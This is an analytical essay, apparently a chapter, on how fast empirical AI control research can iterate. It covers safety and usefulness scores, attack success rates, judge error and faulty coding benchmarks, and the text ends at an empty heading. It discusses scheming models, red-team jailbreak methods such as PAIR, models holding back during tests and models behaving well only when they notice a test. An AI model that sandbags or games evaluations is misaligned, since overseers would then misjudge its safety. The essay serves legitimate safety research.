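# Iteration speed and measurable metrics in empirical AI control research

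## The claim that control research gets fast feedback

AI control is research on safeguards that have to hold even if the AI model is trying to defeat them. These safeguards include a second model that flags suspicious output from the first, limits on the files and tools the model can reach, and human approval for consequential actions. They are mostly familiar from other security work, but control researchers test them under the unusual assumption that the model is hostile and capable, and measure how much harm it could still do.

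*Our Research Agenda*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that present methods cannot guarantee that a model's goals match what people intended. If a model is capable enough to do serious damage, its developer therefore needs some protection that works even if the model's goals are wrong.

AISI's agenda has separate sections for alignment and jailbreak defence, two neighbouring fields that a newcomer can easily confuse with control. Alignment means making the model's aims good so that it does not attempt harm. Jailbreak defence means stopping users from misusing a model through jailbreaks, which are inputs that get it to give help its developer wants it to refuse. If a company has a model write its software, an alignment researcher wants the model to have no wish to plant a security hole. Someone working on jailbreak defence wants to stop an outsider from talking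 the model into writing malware. A control researcher allows that the model may try to plant a security hole, and wants to catch it before the code runs.

### Settings

Control researchers test safeguards in settings, which are fixed sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules. AISI's October 2025 announcement, *Introducing ControlArena*, describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools, often over many steps) has legitimate work to do and also an opportunity to pursue a harmful aim. The setting includes ways to score both the work and the attack.

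Three kinds of setting carry most of the weight in the claim about fast feedback:

- Programming problems from APPS, a public dataset of coding exercises, ask the model for a program that software can then test.
- In bash settings an agent does computer chores by typing commands into a shell, the text interface through which programmers operate a machine.
- ControlArena is AISI's shared library, which packages settings of both these sorts with larger ones that imitate the codebases companies use to run their infrastructure.

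### The claim and its premises

In a footnote to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, calls control "substantially more numbers-go-uppy than alignment". A control researcher can describe the job as making sure that scheming models (models that secretly work against their developers) fail to do harm in standard test settings. The post mostly criticizes Marks's own field, alignment, for lacking such a clear goal. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but Marks thinks alignment researchers have nothing like it. He says that they argue about which approaches are working because they can't measure it, that they defer to a few senior people, and that a typical project gets a single bit of feedback, which is how well readers receive the published paper.

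That remark describes how the work is structured, and Marks gives no timings. AISI comes closer to a claim about speed. In announcing ControlArena, it said the library lets researchers "iterate rapidly in simple settings" and then move to more realistic ones with few changes to their code. It also said that control experiments had until then been slow and expensive because each team had to build its own infrastructure from scratch. AISI hoped the shared library would shorten development time. So in late 2025, one of the field's main backers was describing fast feedback partly as something it was still building.

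Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Researchers treat the model as an attacker, usually by instructing a model to play that part in a test. How closely such a stand-in resembles the real danger is a question for *When a better score does not mean more safety*.
2. They can then see whether a safeguard worked without knowing what the model really wants, because the attack either got through or didn't. The numbers that record this, one for safety and one for usefulness, are the subject of *Scoring safety and usefulness together*.
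3. Software can do the scoring, with nobody reading each result. *What coding problems and agent environments can score automatically* deals with where this is true.
4. So a researcher can get through many iterations quickly. The evidence on hours and money comes in *Timing one iteration and counting its cost*.
5. And the gains show up in the scores. That depends on whether a gain of ordinary size stands out from chance, which is the matter of *How many test runs it takes to see an improvement*.

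Control research differs from alignment research mainly in that it doesn't depend on knowing a model's intentions. A model that behaves well throughout a test may have good aims, or it may have bad aims and have noticed the test, and its behaviour would look the same either way. Control researchers therefore test the model's ability, by telling it to attack and seeing what the safeguard stops. A safeguard that stops the model's best attacks should also stop attacks the same model makes without being told to, whatever its aims are. AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a list of research problems that the institute would like others to take on, defines a control evaluation as one that gives evidence of safety "even in case of intentional scheming".

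"At its best" is a real condition, though. AISI's agenda includes a sketch of a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular place. The sketch rests on red-teaming, which is deliberate attack on a safeguard in order to measure it, and the argument goes through only if three things hold:

- the red team brought out the model's full ability to do the harm in question;
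- the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as they did in the test;
- the developer extrapolates cautiously from test results to real risk.

A model that held back while playing the attacker would break the first of these, and the safeguard would look stronger than it is. AISI plans separate tests for such deliberate underperformance. The model's intentions therefore still matter, but only where they affect the quality of the attack. Checking whether a model is holding back is a narrower problem than working out what it wants in general.

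Researchers use proxies because the most direct feedback can be dangerous to collect. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an essay about which research tasks AI systems could take over, describes this trade-off between directness and safety. The most direct test of a safeguard would be to deploy a dangerous model behind it and wait, which would be very informative but could be catastrophic. Proxies are safe to use but provide less information about the outcome that matters. A control setting is one such proxy. Researchers can rerun it as often as they like because a successful attack inside it harms nobody, but for the same reason they need a further argument before drawing conclusions about a live system from the score.

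A metric can be useful either now, to guide research on today's models, or later, when a developer has to decide whether the safeguards on a dangerous model are good enough to run it. Some researchers who were drawn to control early think its advantage over alignment lies mainly in the later use and is smaller for present research. Fast iteration is a benefit to present research, so the claim about speed concerns the advantage these researchers consider smaller.

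### Iterations, and two loops

An iteration is one cycle of changing a safeguard, testing it, scoring it and deciding what to change next. For example, a researcher might rewrite the monitoring model's instructions, rerun the tasks and compare the new scores with the old ones.

Control research has two kinds of iteration, an inner loop and a much slower outer loop. In the inner loop, software scores each new version against stored tasks and stored attacks. In the outer loop, people or fresh attack procedures try to defeat the new version. Software companies similarly rerun an automatic test suite after every change and occasionally pay outsiders to try to break in. The speed of the test suite is different from the speed at which the company learns about new break-ins, but discussions of control can easily confuse the two.

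The inner loop can run as fast as the computers and the researcher's thinking allow, but the outer loop depends on finding strong attacks. In its list of research problems, AISI notes that control evaluations so far have relied on researchers to correctly identify the most effective attack strategies and test them. It proposes training attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, and this might automate some of the work. Other parts look harder to speed up. Some safeguards include a person who reviews suspicious work. AISI observes that earlier research mostly used AI models in place of these reviewers, and it would like to see studies with real ones, which can go no faster than the reviewers read. Building the settings also takes time. AISI describes it as difficult enough to be an active research area of its own, and estimates that many of the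 problems on its list need teams of three to ten people.

Most of what supporters say about rapid iteration is plausible for the inner loop, which tests each new safeguard against a saved set of attacks. But an intelligent adversary would adapt to the new safeguard. How much control research gains from fast feedback therefore depends on how often the outer loop has to run to update the attacks, and on how many of the inner loop's findings still hold afterward.

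### Why empirical feedback makes research easier to judge

The general case for preferring research with a feedback loop comes from Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith is a philosopher who has since moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. His question is whether AI systems could do alignment research that people could trust, and much of the answer turns on whether anyone can tell good research from bad. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

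- "Number go up" work has a crisp metric, and the main question is whether it improved.
- "Normal science", such as biology or physics, involves fuzzier questions. Was this a good experiment? Does the hypothesis fit the rest of the data? What would be worth trying next?
- Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal proof to settle matters at the time when someone has to judge it. People think, argue and come to a view, and that is the end of the process. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

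Carlsmith sorts research by how it is evaluated, regardless of how much thought it takes. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it against predictions and mathematics.

His argument that the empirical kinds are easier to evaluate is mostly historical. The sciences have made clear progress, and their experts largely agree on what it was, while disagreement in philosophy and futurism has been much more persistent. He credits formal methods and the repeated testing of ideas against data that people can manipulate, which exposes the bad ones. He adds that progress seems harder in neuroscience, where researchers have limited experimental access to the brain, and in economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments. The argument rests on impressions, and he calls the picture "highly simplified", but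 the broad contrast is hard to dispute.

Carlsmith adds that experiments on AI models run at "computer-speeds", while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and that researchers have unusually good access to both a model's behavior and its internal workings. The experiments often need less computing power than work on making models more capable, but he notes that computing costs would climb quickly if safety researchers had to repeatedly train large models from scratch. Many control experiments avoid this because the researcher changes what surrounds the model without changing the model itself.

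None of this is specific to control. Carlsmith is writing about empirical alignment research in general, all of which benefits from the speed of computers. Any advantage specific to control would have to come from its crisp metric, which would put its inner loop in his "number go up" class. Other parts of a control project belong in his other classes. Deciding which attacks to try and interpreting surprising results are normal science. The argument that a good score in a test setting means a real deployment is safe is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Carlsmith says the same of the safety case for an AI system that does alignment research. He also points out that mistakes here are more serious, because a developer can retry a failed training run but may not get another chance after a flawed safety case.

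In the comments under Marks's post, Richard Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron, arguing that great science produces new concepts, which can't be ranked against the old ones on a scale. Marks replied that a real insight should let its owner solve a problem that no one else can, as physicists did in 1945 with the atomic bomb, though he granted that problems chosen in advance might not survive a change of paradigm. Ngo's objection seems weaker against control than against alignment, because one can count stopped attacks without a theory of how artificial minds work. It still applies to the choice of settings. If the tasks leave out the way a future model would actually do damage, the score can rise for years without anyone noticing the omission.

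Alignment research has meanwhile been gaining metrics of its own. In August 2025, Marks could name only one high-quality environment for testing open-ended alignment audits, which are investigations of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. By March 2026 he had co-authored a benchmark for them, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team released 56 models in which they had implanted hidden behaviours, and used an auditing agent to compare which tools help most. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner go further and say that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They built automated researchers that work directly on improving such scores. They also count jailbreaks as an alignment failure, which Marks would not, so part of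 the disagreement about how measurable alignment is comes from defining alignment differently.

So control is no longer the only one of the two with a metric to improve. But its metric should still be informative if the model is deceptive, whereas a deceptive model could score well on an honesty benchmark by behaving well during the test. Jailbreak defence is a harder comparison for control, because researchers there also face an attacker who adapts and count the attacks that get through. They have also completed rounds of attack and repair, including on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's conversations for forbidden help. *Jailbreak defence measured round by round* covers that record, and *Comparing the gain per iteration in the two fields* compares it with control's results.

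## Scoring safety and usefulness together

A company could stop every attack by an AI programmer if it deleted everything the AI wrote. This safeguard would get a perfect safety score, but the company would get no software. Stricter safeguards usually stop more attacks but also block more honest work, so control researchers need to score usefulness as well as safety.

### The two formulas

The safety score is the share of attacks that a safeguard stops:

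safety score = 1 − (successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks)

The fraction in brackets is the attack success rate, which is what papers on jailbreaks usually report. The usefulness score is the share of the unguarded system's performance that remains with the safeguard on:

usefulness score = tasks solved with the safeguard on ÷ tasks solved with it off

Suppose an AI system solves 80 of 100 tasks with no safeguard. System A uses the same model with one safeguard, solves 76 tasks and lets 20% of attacks through. System B uses a different safeguard, solves 68 tasks and lets 8% through. A's safety score is 0.80 and its usefulness score is 76/80, or 0.95. B scores 0.92 for safety and 0.85 for usefulness.

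Usefulness is measured relative to the unguarded system, so the score can mislead when two teams start from different models. A system that keeps 85% of the usefulness of a model that solves 80 tasks will solve 68, while one that keeps all the usefulness of a model that solves 60 will solve only 60. The developer may also have an alternative that doesn't appear in the scores. AISI's example for explaining ControlArena includes a weaker model that is safe but writes poorer code. If such a model could solve 70 of the tasks by itself, the developer would have no reason to run system B.

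The safety score needs a baseline too, because some attacks are clumsy enough to fail without a safeguard. If 30% of attacks fail without a safeguard and 50% fail with one, the safety score is 0.50, but the safeguard accounts for only 0.20 of it.

To interpret either score, a reader needs to know four more things:

- who the attacker was, what it knew and how many tries it had;
- the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded;
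- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest work that the safeguard wrongly blocks or flags;
- the computing cost of running the safeguard.

The attacker matters because the measured rate of harm can change even when the model stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate also depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and how they sample answers.

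Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how large the effect can be within a single attack. They ran nine versions of PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a second model keeps rewording a request until the target complies, on 100 harmful requests to the small open model Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 69% of the requests, the average success rate across versions was 39.7%, and at least one version succeeded on 88% of the requests. The right safety score, meaning the percentage of requests on which the attack fails, depends on the attacker. It is about 60% for an attacker who picks a version at random, 31% for one who knows the best version, and 12% for one who can try all nine.

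An attack that usually succeeds is still a poor test if it beats good and bad safeguards about equally often. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack works 90% of the time on a risky system and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. A single failure is then nine times as likely on the acceptable system as on the risky one. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five failures in a row are less than eight times as likely on the acceptable system.

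The choice of scoring rule can change the result even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, but in only 2.7% when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. It fell from first place among the eight attacks to last. When the team read 50 of the answers, 31 had only translated the request back into English. Nobody has checked the judging model's accuracy on this task, and the team claims no statistical significance for its results, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 93 points. Control researchers similarly have to decide whether an attack succeeds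 when the model writes a security hole, or only when someone could exploit the hole.

False alarms lower the usefulness score when the safeguard blocks a task that the system would have solved. If people check the flagged work and approve it, the score stays high, but the false alarms take up reviewers' time. They take up a lot of it when attacks are rare. For example, if 100 of 100,000 tasks contain attacks, and a monitor flags 92% of attacks and 1% of honest tasks, it flags 92 attacks and 999 honest tasks. Reviewers then have to clear about eleven honest tasks for each attack they find.

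*SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks, measures usefulness only by false alarms, the share of harmless requests that a guardrail stops. It adds computing overhead as a third score because heavy overhead makes a service worse for users and more expensive to run. Overhead also affects whether a comparison is fair. If B's monitor uses ten times as much computing as A's, A might do as well as B with the same amount of computing.

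### Three ways to compare two systems

Two systems are easiest to compare when one is better on both scores. If a third system solved 74 tasks and let 25% of attacks through, nobody would choose it over A unless it was much cheaper to run. This comparison doesn't require deciding how bad an attack is. A and B can't be compared this way, because A is more useful and B is safer.

Researchers can also hold usefulness fixed and compare safety. Many monitors give each piece of work a suspicion score, and the system blocks work that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Researchers could lower A's threshold until A, like B, solves only 68 tasks, and then measure what share of attacks still get through. If 5% do, A is the better system at that level of usefulness, but if 12% do, B is better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) fixed refusals at 0.1% of ordinary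 conversations before comparing jailbreak classifiers.

This gives a clear winner, but only at the chosen level. A might be better for a company that can give up 15% of its output but worse for one that can give up 2%, so checking several thresholds is useful. If the system only checks finished work, researchers can do this without new runs by applying each threshold to the saved suspicion scores. If an agent works in many steps, they may have to rerun the task, because blocking one step changes what the agent does next.

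The remaining way is to weigh the two scores by their costs. Let q be the share of tasks on which the model attacks, L the cost of a successful attack and v the value of a solved task. Assume that each system solves the same share of tasks whether or not there is an attack. The average net value per task is then:

A: 0.76v − 0.20qL

B: 0.68v − 0.08qL

B is preferable when 0.12qL is greater than 0.08v, or when L/v exceeds about 0.67/q. Suppose the model attacks on one task in a thousand, so q is 0.001. Over 1,000 tasks, A solves 80 more than B, while B prevents an average of 0.12 successful attacks. B is therefore preferable if one successful attack does more harm than about 667 (80/0.12) solved tasks do good.

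The same arithmetic covers the two extreme options, if every attack succeeds when there is no safeguard:

| Option | Tasks solved out of 100 | Attacks let through | Best choice at q = 0.001 when L/v is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80 | 100% | below 50 |
| System A | 76 | 20% | 50 to 667 |
| System B | 68 | 8% | 667 to 8,500 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0% | above 8,500 |

If a successful attack does more harm than 8,500 solved tasks do good, the developer should leave the system off, even though it will then solve no tasks, until a better safeguard than B is available.

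Nobody knows q for a model that might be scheming. A bank can estimate from past cases how often its customers commit fraud, but control researchers usually tell the model to attack, so their tests measure how often attacks succeed and not how often a model would try one. L is hard to estimate as well. Still, the calculation uses only the product of q and L, and a rough range for qL/v may be enough. B is the best of the four options whenever qL/v is between 0.67 and 8.5, so a developer who is confident that it is between 1 and 5 can choose B without a more precise estimate.

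Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, developed a general method for comparing classifiers when people don't know the costs precisely. They plot each classifier by its hits and false alarms, and keep those on the outer edge of the plot, known as the convex hull. Each classifier on the edge is the best choice for some combination of costs. The same idea works for safeguards, and it can rule out a system that no single rival beats on both scores. Suppose a system solves 70 tasks and lets 15% of attacks through. It is safer than A and more useful than B. But a developer who used A on a random 58% of tasks and B on the rest would also let 15% of attacks through, and would solve nearly 73 tasks. (This assumes that the attacker can't tell which safeguard it is facing.)

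The cost formula leaves out some factors that could change the decision. It ignores computing costs, so if B costs c more per task to run than A, B has to prevent enough damage to cover 0.08v + c. The formula also treats all successful attacks as equally damaging. If successful attacks do at least 2.5 times as much damage on average under B as under A, B has no safety advantage, because 2.5 times 8% is 20%. The value of q might also depend on the safeguard. A model that attacks only when it is likely to succeed might attack less often under B, and if it attacked half as often, the break-even point would fall from 667 to 500. With only 100 tasks, part of the gap between 76 and 68 could also be luck.

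### Why attack success rates from two papers rarely compare

All three methods assume that A and B faced the same attacks under the same scoring rule. If A's 20% came from one paper and B's 8% from another, the difference would usually mean very little. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) uses measurement theory to explain why. Social scientists use this theory to judge whether a number captures an abstract quality such as intelligence or democracy. Most of the paper's examples are jailbreaks, but it applies the argument to attack success rates in general.

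They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the usual treatment. Doctors want to know what these rates imply for other patients, so the rates serve as estimates of another quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the usual treatment would be a mistake however many patients took part, because the estimands are different.

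An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, what range of harmful goals the attacker might have, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions: conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate, and measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate.

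Conceptual coherence often fails because papers allow different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival. The rival got one answer per request. The paper's own method generated 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

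1 − (1 − p)^K

If each answer has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 independent answers succeeds is 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 models, a single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. The large gains came from sampling many answers under settings that make them more varied.

They also sent unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries, and the best scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the 17 methods scored well below plain repetition.

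Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of tries. One attack rewrites the request, and the other wraps it in a story. The rewriting attack won by 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 answers and the story attack only one. When each could generate at most five, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

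In AI control, the effect of repeated attacks depends on what happens after one fails. If a model makes ten independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% for system A and 57% for system B. If the developer shuts the model down after the first caught attack, the chances stay at the single-attack rates of 20% and 8%. AISI designed ControlArena so that researchers can estimate the effect of such rules across many tasks. Two papers could report very different rates for the same safeguard if one counted single attacks and the other counted whole deployments.

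A measurement can be invalid even when the estimands match, for example because the test requests are poorly chosen. In the study of 17 jailbreak methods, the supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues think that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They call seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A high success rate on requests like these is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

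The other cause is error by the judge, the person or program that decides whether each attack worked. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 0.5, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. They also cite a published case in which the choice of judge changed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave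 success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as judge gave 64% and 36%.

Much of this criticism applies less when one team compares two versions of its own safeguard, because the team can use the same tasks, attacks, number of tries and scorer for both, as an inner loop does. Judge error can still be a problem, because a new safeguard may change what the model's output looks like and so how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, and correcting the rates statistically where the errors differ a lot.

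Comparisons between teams are harder to fix. Kaur agrees with the criticism but not that it makes safety benchmarks almost worthless, and argues that a result can still support specific claims that people can work out in advance. This requires a paper to describe its procedure, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a curve of success against the number of tries, along with records of individual attempts. Other researchers could then compare two papers' safeguards at the same number of tries and apply one scoring rule to both sets of saved answers. If the papers used different attackers, someone would still have to rerun the attacks.

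## What coding problems and agent environments can score automatically

Fast iteration requires software that can reliably check whether a model completed its task and whether an attack succeeded. Software does this well when a task has a definite answer, as most programming exercises do, but less well when an agent has spent an hour editing files and filling in forms.

### Programming problems and hidden tests

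In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete. The easiest involve tasks like counting the vowels in a string, and the hardest are at the level of national and international student contests. Half the problems are for training models and half for testing them.

Scoring software runs the model's program on prepared inputs and compares its output with the right answers. The problems in the test half have 21 such tests on average. According to *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), the problem statement always leaves out at least one of them, so a program that only reproduces the worked examples should fail. Scoring takes seconds. Contest problems usually have a time limit, often about two seconds per test, so 21 tests would take less than a minute even if run one after another.

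Hendrycks and colleagues report the average share of tests passed and strict accuracy, which is the share of problems on which the program passes every test. The best model they tried, GPT-Neo, passed about 10% of the tests but fully solved only 1.1% of the problems. Strict accuracy is the natural basis for a usefulness score, because a program that gives wrong answers in some cases isn't much use.

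A program can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests miss the cases where it fails. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for such programs among problems with very few tests. GPT-Neo had passed 12 problems with two tests each, and 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. They report an error rate below 1% because they divide the 8 by the 886 two-test problems that GPT-Neo hadn't really solved. That rate measures how often wrong programs passed. Two-thirds of the programs that passed were wrong, because GPT-Neo wrote so few correct ones.

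A better-known figure comes from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for competitive programming. Li, Choi and colleagues examined 50 programs that passed the tests for APPS problems and found that 60% were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow. With only 50 programs, the true share of wrong ones could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The programs also came from a small model that had 10,000 tries at each problem, which gives wrong programs many chances to pass.

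So the 60% figure shouldn't be applied to a strong model that gets one try. If the model truly solves a share s of the problems, and a share f of its wrong programs pass the tests, then

share of passes that are wrong = f(1 − s) ÷ [s + f(1 − s)]

If a model solves 80% of the problems, only about 7% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, even if 30% of its wrong programs pass (f = 0.3). Such errors become less common as models improve, though a strong model's mistakes may be subtler and harder for tests to catch, which would raise f.

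These errors can make a safeguard seem to reduce usefulness less than it does. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems and 30% of its wrong programs pass the tests, the software counts 86 as solved. If a safeguard makes the model's work worse, so that the model solves only 60, then 12 of the 40 wrong programs pass and the software counts 72. The measured usefulness score is 72/86, or 0.84, while the true one is 60/80, or 0.75. A safeguard that blocks a random quarter of the programs causes no such error, since a blocked program can't pass the tests.

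Better tests prevent most wrong passes. For their own dataset, Li and colleagues randomly altered existing test inputs and kept the new ones for which 30 correct programs produced the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12 to 204, and the share of wrong passes fell from 62% to 4%, though many slow programs still passed. Generating the extra tests took up to ten hours of processor time per problem, but a research team has to do it only once.

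These automatic scores don't measure safety. A program with a planted fault can pass the same tests as one without, so control researchers need a separate check that detects the fault.

#### Are the problems now too easy?

In 2021 the best models could barely solve any APPS problems. Current models almost certainly solve a large majority, judging by their results on harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest flagship model, reports scores on several coding benchmarks but not APPS. The APPS problems and many of their solutions have been public for years, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out.

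Easy problems may not reveal the damage a safeguard does to a model's work. A model with ability to spare can solve a simple exercise despite a clumsy safeguard, then fail with the same safeguard on a large codebase. A high score without the safeguard isn't a difficulty in itself, because a safeguard that damages the work on the test problems will still lower the score.

Easy problems also leave little room to compare the strong model with a weaker one that the developer trusts. If the strong model solves 98% of the problems and the trusted one solves 95%, even a perfect safeguard could gain only three points over using the trusted model alone. Errors in the tests could easily be that large. APPS is still a quick way to find out whether a safeguard works at all, but it's a poor guide to how much useful work a developer would lose by using it.

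### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench uses harder and more realistic problems. Each task gives the model a bug report from an open-source Python project, then automatically runs the tests the project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%, usually because the tests would reject correct work:

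- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on a detail that the model had no way of knowing, such as the name of a new function.
- In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model tended to fail, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the maximum score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. But models did solve some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every model in the audit could also reproduce fixes or descriptions from some tasks, which means it had seen those tasks in training.

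OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a lower figure of 15–24% from a separate audit, but that figure includes only tasks that are impossible to solve.

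Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which had already led Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, to drop the benchmark.

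Faulty tests distort a usefulness score less than a ranking of models. A task that is impossible with the safeguard on is usually impossible with it off, so it lowers both success counts and mostly cancels out. Such tasks still waste runs, which reduces the effective sample size. Memorized solutions are a bigger problem, because a safeguard that would hinder the model on new tasks may have no effect on tasks whose solutions it has memorized.

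The audits also show how much human work goes into an automatic score. Six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, for a total of 828 reviews, and five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 1,430. Control researchers don't have to repeat this work in every iteration, but if they skip it altogether, they may spend many iterations improving a safeguard's score on faulty tests.

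### Agents that work for hours

In an agent environment, the model types commands, edits files or uses websites. There is often no single output to check, so the software examines the state of the computer afterwards. In a simple bash setting, it might check whether a file exists and has the right contents. Larger environments need many such checks.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, illustrates the scoring problem, although it isn't a control setting. Its 108 tasks involve office work such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Software checks the final result against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Most check files and records directly, but some results, such as the tone of an email, need another AI model's judgement.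 Those judgements account for 11.5% of the total score.

Long runs are expensive because the agent's developer pays for computation each time the agent looks at the results of its actions and decides what to do next. At its highest-scoring settings, Claude Opus 4.8 made an average of 482 tool calls per task and cost about $72 per task, so running it once on all 108 tasks would cost about $7,800.

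Long runs should also vary more, because more can go wrong. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that ruins the task. An agent that takes 30 actions will succeed 97% of the time, so repeated runs will nearly always agree. With 480 actions, it will succeed only 62% of the time, and the variance of a single result is about eight times as large. Small changes in reliability also affect long tasks more. If the error rate doubles, success falls from 97% to 94% on the short task but from 62% to 38% on the long one. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

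The results are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

#### Full completion and partial credit

The benchmark has two scoring rules. Full completion counts only tasks with a perfect score, while partial credit averages the scores of all tasks. The choice of rule makes an enormous difference:

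| Model | Tasks | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 108, June release | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 108, June release | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline tasks, August release | Not given | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline tasks, August release | Not given | 72.6% |

The last two rows are from OpenAI's announcement of Astra. Astra's 72.6% is partial credit, so comparing it with Opus 4.8's 20.6% doesn't show that Astra completes more than three times as many tasks. The comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, though the two scores come from different releases and different sets of tasks. The offline set leaves out tasks that need internet access and contains 82 of the 108, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same release. In that paper, the setup for one task failed and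 the task was scored as zero, a choice that can change the average by up to 1.2 points.

The scoring rule can also change which model scores higher. Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 by about five points on full completion but trails it by half a point on partial credit.

In control research, partial credit shows small changes in the quality of work that a pass-or-fail score would miss. But it can hide the damage a safeguard does. Suppose a safeguard wrongly stops an agent just before it submits an expense claim. If the task has 27 equal checkpoints and the agent misses only the last one, it still scores 96%, even though nobody received the claim. Publishing both scores lets readers see this damage.

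#### Errors in the checks

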